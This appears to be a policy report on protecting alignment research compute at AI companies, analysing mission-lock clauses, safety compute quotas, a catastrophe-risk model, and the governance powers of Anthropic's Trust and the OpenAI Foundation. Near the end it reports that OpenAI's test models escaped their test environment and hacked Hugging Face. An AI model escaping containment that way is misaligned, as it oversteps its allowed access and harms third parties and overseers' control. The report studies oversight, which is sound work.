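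> 6. The company shall make up any shortfall within two quarters and add 25% of the missing amount. Until then, it shall not begin a training run that uses more than 10% of research compute without the guardian's consent.
> 7. Nobody may waive or amend this clause without the guardian's written consent.

The clause still works as the total grows, since the minimum rises with it. Managers would have more success weakening the clause by narrowing what counts toward the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a developer spends on the way to a finished system, because a narrower measure leaves out real work. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models made up about 12% of MiniMax's research compute. If the clause covered only those runs, a 10% minimum would protect about 1.2% of research compute.

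The first paragraph still has a gap. A company could sell computing to an outside firm, count that firm as a customer, and buy back the training data the firm produces. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes this trick and proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. The clause would need a similar ban.

Relabelling is harder to stop. The exclusions in the third paragraph deal with the largest items, such as OpenAI's new safety monitoring, which adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all of a company's research, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 chips, or about 17%. A company that could count it would meet a 10% minimum without running any long-horizon experiments. Even with the exclusions, deciding a project's "main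 purpose" takes judgement, and a manager can describe many projects as alignment work. An outside panel that read the list of projects each year would catch the obvious cases but probably miss the subtle ones.

The fourth paragraph deals with old chips. If an old chip does a fifth of the work of a new one, 10,000 old chips count as only 2,000 new ones. Alignment researchers also need chips that are connected closely enough to run the newest model, so the clause also mentions the kind of cluster. The clause doesn't guarantee access to the model itself or enough researchers to use the chips, and a serious version would have to cover both.

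The penalty for a breach would apply automatically. A company that fell short by 4,000 chips for one quarter would owe 5,000 chips for a quarter, and its next large training run would have to wait until it had provided them. The guardian wouldn't need to decide that a shortfall justified firing anyone. If executives ignored the clause, the guardian could ask a court to enforce it as a contract, and a judge would find a requirement of 10% of a defined total much easier to apply than a duty to balance profit against the good of humanity.

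The guardian would still have to resist pressure to consent to every exception. The agreement also needs to outlast the research, or the team could be left without a guarantee, as the Ben & Jerry's Foundation was when its ten-year guarantee expired.

### Minimum shares for every company

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites both as forerunners of newer proposals.

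The most detailed of these proposals comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It wants the United States government to require each leading company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The main aim is to slow AI development, and the safety minimum redirects some of the freed compute to safety research.

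Auditors with extensive access to the companies would enforce the shares. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the auditors would mainly check that companies published the results and code produced with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

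The AI Futures Project acknowledges that publication could make the research less informative about a company's real systems, because the company might keep its production code out of the experiments to prevent leaks. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the minimum once the rules worked. The group calls its ideas tentative and says it developed them in less than a week.

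The paper's preferred long-term system is a limit on the risk each company may create, with outside experts estimating the risk. But the paper admits that this might not encourage enough long-run safety research, since a company can lower this month's risk without preparing for later systems. That is a good reason to keep a compute minimum for long-horizon work even if regulators adopt a risk limit.

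Other proposals would take effect only after a trigger. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests devoting 25% of compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance, and more at higher scores. The strongest public model at the time of a damaging hack in 2026 scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, so a rise of 36 points would multiply it about 150 times. A loss of around $5 billion would then become one of around $700 billion, which is ptd's figure for the Chernobyl disaster.

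The 25% comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that goes to safety, which ptd puts at 20–30%. Neither number is a strong basis for a rule, as ptd partly concedes. The cost of a reactor's safety equipment is weak evidence of how much research an unsolved problem needs.

IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* also favours a trigger, but it would rely on incentives. If automated AI research crossed a defined risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and talent into serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. Companies could satisfy that policy through product work alone, so it would do little to protect long-horizon research.

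No such minimum is in force. In September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Gan notes that the accord provides for independent auditors and oversight by a board committee but specifies no amount of compute for safety research.

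### Who should give up the compute

If a rule guarantees some research a minimum share of a company's chips, those chips have to come from another use. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare taking them from customers with taking them from capability research. The model follows one company from when AI can do all of the company's coding to when AI outperforms the best human experts at almost everything.

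The company starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. If nothing changes, it reaches the end point in 18 months, and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way. Gan took the 18-month and 75% figures from the AI Futures Project, which had offered them only as an example.

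In the model, the chance of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H),

where H adds up the danger over the whole period. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies the danger at each moment by e^(−S), so knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. If safety research has a share s of compute, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 0.05).

This equals 1 at the starting share of 5% and about 1.36 at 14.8%, so almost tripling the compute speeds up learning by only 36%.

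Gan then lets a regulator move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. The regulator can use this allowance in different ways.

| Safety research's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until capability is 30% of the way to the end point, then 5% | 52.1% |
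| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

In Gan's baseline result, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, which corresponds to roughly halving H, from 1.39 to 0.71. When the starting risk is 25%, a similar plan lowers it to 14%. These figures come from a calibrated model, and nobody has observed a company reducing risk in this way. Gan also assumes that safety research works, setting its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

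The comparisons between plans are therefore more informative than the percentages. In the model, early safety work is so valuable that a simple two-stage rule, which a board could write in one sentence, does almost as well as the most complicated plan. The high value of early work conflicts with ptd's proposal, which would begin at a score of 205, close to the end of Gan's period at about 210, by an estimate ptd cites. It is also hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's view that time late in the process is worth more because smarter AI systems can help with alignment.

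The two sides disagree about how much easier safety research will become. Gan's model could support raising safety research's share over time relative to customers' share only if safety research became more than three times as productive during the period. If AI systems soon do most alignment research themselves, a gain that large doesn't seem far-fetched.

Gan finds no single answer to whether the chips should come from customers or from capability research. Taking chips from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking them from capability research delays better models, but also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. In the baseline, taking chips from customers does less harm if customers can use the chips that capability research no longer needs at the end of the period. Once capability research has more than 64% of compute, taking chips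 from it does less harm, because a small cut to its share then delays progress less.

Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. Gan still concludes from the accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research. Anthropic's existing floor would make this harder, since Rao said it protects model development even when customers don't get enough compute.

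Gan's model leaves out the problem that mission locks are supposed to solve. It assumes that a regulator can see how a company uses its compute and can enforce the shares, and that the company has no aims of its own. Real managers could deliver the chips late or relabel the work, which would make the reduction in risk smaller.

### Money from outside the company

Funders outside a company can avoid these struggles by paying for alignment research themselves. Company executives can't reassign a nonprofit's researchers to test the next product, and a bad quarter at the company doesn't have to end a four-year project.

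The sums could be large. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the fund in October 2026 and would start it with 5% of its stock. That is about $48 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Spending 5% of this each year would provide $2.4 billion, or about 6% of what Anthropic was paying for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The board could add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a base, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

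None of this is a commitment to alignment research. When Anthropic announced the plan, stockholders still had to approve it, and the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. If Anthropic's executives choose the recipients, the fund will have little of the independence that makes outside money attractive. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but they too can choose other causes.

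The OpenAI Foundation shows how broad such giving can be. Its three initial programmes cover life sciences, civil society and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in recent grants for health and biology datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists another $50 million for 163 community nonprofits. These grants may be excellent uses of money, but they don't pay for alignment experiments. The resilience programme could fund such experiments, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, formerly a trustee at Anthropic, joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

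Independent nonprofits work on a much smaller scale than AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant. That would have bought less than 1% of Anthropic's 2025 research compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Stan also reports that the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies going public. Funders whose wealth is in AI shares would lose money if the companies slowed down for safety, at least until the funders sold their shares.

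Even a rich nonprofit can't buy an unreleased model. Outsiders can freely study models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models, which is enough for many useful experiments. But a researcher who wants to know whether a company's newest system has picked up a hidden goal during training needs that system, and probably its training records.

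Redwood's investigation shows that companies sometimes give outsiders access. But the companies decide when, and a team can't plan four years of work around occasional invitations. Outside money would protect research better if it came with a contract for access to new models, perhaps with the researchers working inside the company under its security rules.

### Spending without results, and safety work that speeds up AI

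Critics say quotas reward teams for using up their allocation. A team with 3,000 unused chips near the end of a quarter might rerun an old experiment at a larger scale to reach its minimum. A board that sees the 10% quota met in every report may also stop asking whether the research is any good.

The model clause reduces the first problem by setting a lower minimum for each quarter than for the whole year, so a team can wait until an experiment is ready. Outside reviewers could help with the second by judging the programme every two years or so, much as universities use peer review. Quarterly bidding has its own bias towards projects that can show something by the next meeting.

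The objection is stronger against a very large quota. Safety research took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, by the company's estimate. Moving to 25% would give each safety researcher about four times as many chips unless the team grew too, and they might learn little from many of the extra experiments. AI systems can increasingly use compute that the researchers can't. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research already took about 12% of the company's research compute that week. Still, a modest minimum that rises as the team learns to use it seems safer than an immediate jump.

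The other common objection is that safety work can make AI more capable. Training on people's judgements, for example, also made ChatGPT a better product. A large safety quota might therefore speed up the development of the systems it is supposed to make safe.

The AI Futures Project proposes publishing the research, which removes much of a company's reason to disguise capability research as safety research. Publication doesn't remove the harm from accidental capability advances, and could increase it, because every competitor can use a published result. As an alternative, the group suggests keeping the work private while auditors estimate how much it would improve the company's models, and adjusting the minimum accordingly. This would require more skill from the auditors but reveal less to competitors.

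Gan tested fixed shares under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten cases where safety research didn't advance capability, a share chosen in advance raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points over the best fixed share for that case. In the other three, where it did, the gap reached 5.9 points with the smallest budget, even if customers could use all the freed chips. The fixed share was too cautious there because faster progress reduced what customers lost and left room for more safety compute. People who think faster progress is itself the danger won't find that reassuring and have good reason to want auditors to measure safety research's side effects on capability.

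### Four questions that divide the views

The disagreement about what a mission guardian can do for research comes down to four questions.

1. How far do a guardian's legal powers reach? A guardian that can already block a cut or demand the figures may not need a new budget rule. One that controls only board seats has to work through other people.
2. How do managers behave under a board that a guardian has chosen? If they fund long-horizon research without a rule, choosing directors is enough. If they favour the next model as much as other companies' managers do, it isn't.
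3. Can anyone outside management see what the research receives? A guardian that can't see a shortfall can't fire anyone over it, and it can't enforce a minimum share either.
4. Does this kind of control lead to more long-term research? If companies with mission-minded owners invest no more in it than others do, the case for relying on guardians is weak, and the case for binding the budget or leaving it to executives is stronger.

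## What Anthropic's trust, founders and board can decide

The reach of a guardian's legal powers at Anthropic changed in the autumn of 2026, when the company sold shares to the public. It filed its registration statement, the S-1, on 26 October. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed. Investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion.

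The S-1 describes voting rules that Anthropic planned to introduce around the closing, so they should now be in force. They leave the Trust with a majority of the board seats and give the seven co-founders a majority of most other votes. Stockholders don't vote on how Anthropic divides its chips, although some founders help make that decision as executives.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. The table draws on the summary of their rights on the cover pages of Anthropic's S-1 and on *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). "General votes" are votes on matters that stockholders decide together, including the election of any director the Trust doesn't choose.

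| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
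| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The founders' single Class F share gives them a majority of general votes, and Anthropic can't dilute that majority by issuing more stock. A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the group votes.

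The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan as saying it would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. That could help long-horizon alignment research, because outside shareholders couldn't vote out directors for allowing a four-year project they consider a waste of money. But they also couldn't vote out directors for cancelling a project they want to continue.

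Public investors decide a general vote only when no majority of the founders agrees, because the Class F share then splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Suppose investors propose that Anthropic publish how much compute its alignment teams receive, and three founders support the proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 30% of the Class A votes are in favour, 30% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the proposal fails. Even if it passed, such a proposal would normally be only a recommendation to the board.

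Dario Amodei has some extra influence in a deadlock. Two charities have irrevocably given him the right to vote their shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Since the listing, stockholders need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price, to sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission. A lawsuit over the alignment budget would still probably fail.

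### Who fills the board seats

The Trust began with the right to fill one of five board seats. According to Morley and colleagues, this number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust now fills four of them.

Before the offering, according to loops, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders now decide all three seats through their Class F share, so outside investors have lost control of the only seat they filled.

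The Trust has a board majority only when all four of its seats are filled. It gained that majority in April 2026 but lost it in practice in May, when Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. For at least four months, Amodei could therefore have settled a tied budget vote against all of the Trust's directors.

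The trustees may have had good reasons for the delay. One of them left for a job at Anthropic in August, and they may have wanted a new director who would suit a listed company. Still, filling board seats is their strongest power, and if they had expected to need their majority, they would probably have had a candidate ready. The Trust itself also had an empty seat in late October, so its four remaining members could split evenly over whom to appoint.

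Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust controls most of the board seats. This exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She can therefore help choose candidates for the board that oversees her and other senior executives, though presumably not for the Trust's seats.

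The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, so a hostile investor would need years to replace them all.

Such a board could also make it harder for the Trust to correct its mistakes. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Unless the charter keeps an exception for the Trust, trustees who thought a director had stopped caring about alignment research might have to wait up to three years to replace that director.

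### Who can overrule the Trust

Before the offering, a large enough majority of stockholders could end the Trust's power. In 2023, Anthropic said that the required majority would grow as the Trust gained seats.

For years outsiders could not tell how large this majority was, but they did know that Amazon and Google, two of the biggest investors, would not count towards it. An update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a TIME passage in which Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said that neither company had voting shares. Anthropic's Series B investors, who had bought their shares in an early funding round, had no voting shares either.

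When loops examined the charter in early October 2026, it contained no way for stockholders to overrule the Trust. Stockholders could convert the Trust's special share into ordinary stock only if the trustees agreed. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret, and urged Anthropic to publish it. Anthropic published it less than three weeks later. Rijo lists both the trust agreement and a separate founders' agreement among the 33 exhibits to the S-1.

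The offering seems to have moved the power to overrule the Trust towards people inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees can overrule it together. The employees' share of that power probably depends on their Class E shares, which Popular AI describes as giving them a vote on specified protections. An employee who goes to work for a competitor loses these shares.

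This matters most if the Trust's directors ever want to fire Amodei. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei's co-founders and employees could overrule the Trust even if all four directors voted to dismiss him for giving alignment research too few resources. The employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they would also have a formal vote.

The founders and employees might side with the Trust instead. Some of them work on alignment and, unlike most outside investors, would know whether the complaint was true. A majority of the founders would presumably have to support an override, and they might not all back Amodei if he had broken a promise to the company's researchers. So the trustees would need to know what the staff thought before acting, and would have little hope of success if they had only ever talked to senior executives.

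Anthropic has also planned for someone who doesn't share its mission acquiring the Trust's share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Because that purpose is very broad, it would do little to protect any particular research budget.

### What the trustees can learn and what they can stop

Anthropic says in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they can't set the share of research compute that goes to alignment or rule on individual requests for chips.

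The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain events. The two examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the sale of a majority of the company's shares. Both are rare and hard to reverse, and the trustees can ask their directors to oppose them.

The trustees could do more for an alignment team by giving advice and using their right to request information. For example, a trustee could ask each quarter what resources the teams requested and what they received. This would stay within the limits in the S-1 because the trustee wouldn't be managing anything.

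The S-1 suggests that the Trust has less power to block decisions than The Wall Street Journal reported, since the Trust's share carries no vote on the matters that stockholders decide together. The Trust can most reliably block a decision by having its directors vote against it. In an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Journal reported that the Trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The article came out four days before Anthropic filed the trust agreement.

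Those directors have much more power over research than the trustees do. The limits in the S-1 apply to the Trust, while Delaware law puts the whole business under the board's direction. If all four of the Trust's seats were filled, the directors in them could outvote the other three and require board approval for any large cut to alignment compute. They could also order executives to report quarterly on what the alignment teams received.

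The founders couldn't easily use their majority of general votes to reverse such an order. Stockholders can change a company's bylaws, but in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008) the Delaware Supreme Court held that bylaws should govern how a board makes decisions, not dictate the decisions. The founders would do better to persuade one of the four directors or to join with the employees to overrule the Trust.

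So the Trust has more legal power than the S-1's denial suggests. It can't set a research budget, but it can choose four directors who can. But directors have to use their own judgement, and the Trust can't give them binding orders. It would have to find candidates who already wanted to protect alignment research, or persuade directors to protect it after they joined.

### The safety and risk committee

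This work would fit most naturally with the board's safety and risk committee. The Trust appointed one of the committee's two members, Narasimhan, and loops infers by elimination that it also appointed the other, Liddell.

KSL's report on the S-1 named the committee's members but didn't mention any power over compute, staff or research plans. Under Delaware law, the board or the bylaws set a committee's powers, within limits that would still let it review a research budget. Outsiders can learn very little from the committee's name alone, because the board could let it approve cuts to alignment compute or limit it to hearing reports about new models.

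Even a committee with broad powers would be short of time. As a made-up example, suppose it meets for three hours each quarter, or 12 hours a year. If it spends an hour on each of six new models and four hours on security and legal compliance, it has two hours left for everything else. A four-year alignment project might get ten minutes. Narasimhan also runs one of the world's largest drug companies, and there will always be a more urgent Anthropic release to discuss.

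The board could avoid this by giving the committee one fixed task, such as comparing each alignment team's budget with what the team received. If an adviser prepared the comparison, the committee would need to discuss only the shortfalls.

### The safety policy change as a test

The people who oversee Anthropic have already faced one decision in which safety and competition conflicted. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it will handle the risks of increasingly capable models. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped these commitments in February 2026.

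The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, proposed changes to it. The board approved them after consulting the Trust, so the trustees had a right to give their opinion but no veto.

The Trust's directors didn't have a majority at the time either. They held at most three of six seats until April, when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment and they gained a majority. If all three had opposed the change and the other directors had supported it, the vote would have been tied. Amodei could then have broken the tie if the rule in the later charter already applied.

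Outsiders don't know whether any of the trustees opposed it. They may have agreed that pausing alone would only hand the lead to less careful companies. Or they may have objected and lost.

What happened later makes agreement somewhat more likely. The Trust's directors held four of the seven seats from April, so they could have tried to restore the commitments before Kreps left in May. The trustees could also have filled Kreps's seat and tried again. But in the October S-1, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic still regarded slowing down as something the whole industry had to do together. Either the Trust's directors accepted this view or they didn't think it was worth a fight with the founders.

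The Trust hasn't failed if it agreed with executives for good reasons, but the case is still discouraging for anyone who hopes it will protect research budgets. The policy was public, and the company could not change it without a board vote and a consultation with the trustees. Those safeguards didn't preserve Anthropic's best-known promise, and none of them applies when a research leader cuts an alignment team's chips.

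On the other hand, a pause could cost Anthropic billions of dollars and remove it from the leading companies, while spending a few percent of research compute on alignment would cost far less. Trustees who wouldn't insist on a pause might well insist on a modest research budget. The February decision is therefore better evidence of how the Trust treats very expensive commitments than of how it would treat alignment research.

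The trustees could tell the public more through the public benefit report that Anthropic plans to publish every year. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with commentary from the Trust. In that commentary, the trustees could state each year whether the alignment teams had received the compute in their budgets, without revealing anything about the experiments.

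### Binding promises to suppliers and investors

Anthropic already accepts binding rules about its resources when suppliers and investors ask for them. Rijo describes five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google that Anthropic filed with its S-1. Some of the money depends on how many chips arrive or on Anthropic's revenue. Google, for example, can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

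A revenue target can make it more expensive to give chips to researchers. Suppose Anthropic is $1 billion short of a target that would unlock $10 billion. Taking chips away from customers would then cost the company the revenue those chips normally earn, and could also delay or forfeit the $10 billion. An executive might postpone an alignment experiment for another quarter, and could cite the contract as the reason. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell how often this might happen.

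The agreement with Broadcom shows how a contract can limit later budgets. Broadcom committed up to $42 billion to cover the fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes for leased equipment. The debt normally carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the amount it owes every quarter. If Anthropic had borrowed the full $42 billion, the first year's interest would be about $3.9 billion, almost as much as Epoch AI estimated Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025.

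Directors who want to protect alignment research therefore have to speak up before the company signs such a contract, because afterward the company owes the payments even if the board changes.

Investors have also had approval rights over some decisions. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter referred to a confidential list of decisions that needed approval from either 61% of the directors (five on a board of seven) or the director elected by preferred investors. A similar rule could require the safety and risk committee's consent before executives cut alignment compute below a stated level.

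### Decisions and the people who make them

The table's entries for the annual budget and large compute contracts are based on the assumption that Anthropic follows the usual practice at large companies. "Four directors" means any four of the seven voting together, which could be the four whom the Trust chooses.

| Decision | Who proposes it | Who approves it | Who can block it | What is not public |
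|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Trustees for four seats, and probably the nominating committee for the other three | The Trust for its four seats and the founders for the rest | Founders and employees together, by overruling the Trust | Whether trustees ask candidates about alignment research |
| Chief executive | Directors | A majority of the board | Four directors, although founders and employees could overrule the Trust afterwards | Who might succeed Amodei |
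| Annual budget | The chief executive and chief financial officer | Normally the board | Four directors | How much compute each research team is due |
| Large compute contracts | Executives | Normally the board | Four directors, before the company signs | Chip prices, Google's revenue targets and the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's money |
| Safety policy | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The board, after consulting the Trust | Four directors, while the Trust itself can only advise | The trustees' advice and the directors' votes |
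| Team budgets | Research teams | Research leaders and top executives | The board, if it chooses to step in | What teams requested, what they received and when |

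## What OpenAI's foundation and safety committee can decide

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than the Trust has over Anthropic. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, while the Trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven, and one of the Foundation's committees can stop the release of a model. Before October 2025, though, the same nonprofit could have set OpenAI's research budget itself.

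### Before and after October 2025

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition that had fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan, calls this management-level control. The subsidiary's operating agreement also put the mission above everything else.

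The nonprofit's board would therefore have needed only a simple vote to reserve a fifth of OpenAI's chips for alignment research. The board still had that power when managers were refusing the Superalignment team's requests, so its legal right to set the budget didn't protect the team.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business and leaving the nonprofit only charitable work in areas such as health care and education. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed this plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California prompted it to. The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The first four rows of the table draw on Not For Private Gain's comparison, and the last row follows from them.

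| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board managed it | The Foundation appoints a separate board |
| When the mission comes before profit | Always | On safety and security issues |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2% of the equity, plus all profits above a cap | 26% of the shares at the closing, plus a warrant that could bring more |
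| Who can set the research budget | The nonprofit's board | The company's board |

The Foundation's power over directors comes from its Class N stock. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and they can't choose the replacements. When the Foundation held 26% of the shares, investors needed about 90% of the remaining votes to remove a director it supported (66.7 ÷ 74), assuming one vote per share. Investors would therefore have been unlikely to remove directors for approving a costly alignment programme as long as the Foundation backed them.

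### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The most detailed public record of the new arrangement is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. It includes a list of reserved matters. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
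- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that votes on directors, with some exceptions;
- change its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder.

All six concern who controls the company and what it is for. The parties could also have included, for example, any cut that takes alignment research below a tenth of research compute, but none of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs mentions compute, a research budget or the number of people who work on safety. Delaware's published summary of its own conditions doesn't mention them either.

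One of OpenAI's undertakings requires it to publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI commits to doing the research required to make AGI safe, but doesn't give an amount. OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise would bind the company legally only if the legal charter contained it, which it doesn't. The same presumably applies to the research commitment.

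The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to AI models, advanced research and employees. If the two can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Read generously, this clause would let the Foundation run its own alignment research. For example, it might ask for 5,000 chips and ten researchers for four years, and the company would have to provide them. That would be a stronger claim on resources than any Anthropic's trustees are known to have. But the clause's examples suggest help with the Foundation's own programmes more than access to large numbers of the company's chips, and the detailed agreement isn't public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also seems to have ruled out this use. He testified in May 2026 that the company does the AI research and that the nonprofit is "not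 a research organization", according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

The clause would easily cover a much smaller request, such as two or three technical staff to track what the alignment teams ask for and receive. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. That overstates the text, which obliges the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs but doesn't set a minimum number of staff.

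### The Safety and Security Committee

The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the committee in September 2026. He and Kolter are the only Foundation directors not on the company's board, so any other members of the committee serve on both boards.

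Christiano can tell long-horizon alignment research from release testing without relying on executives, an ability that Anthropic's Trust still lacks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined to help oversee how OpenAI manages that risk, and in explaining why, he didn't mention research budgets among the committee's tasks.

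Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly gives its directors, and any additional material on safety and security that they receive. This access is broad, but if research leaders allocate chips without telling the directors, Kolter won't see the figures unless he asks for them.

The committee may also not hear about safety incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests was unnecessary. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody did, the committee is unlikely to hear about an alignment experiment that starts eight months late.

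The committee's powers are strongest over OpenAI's models. It oversees how the company handles safety and security when developing and deploying them, and the company must give it an effective right to approve actions in this area. The committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards.

Kolter testified that the committee had used this power to formally request two delays, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models too. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of working oversight than anything public about Anthropic's Trust, although he didn't say how long the delays lasted or what the company did in the meantime.

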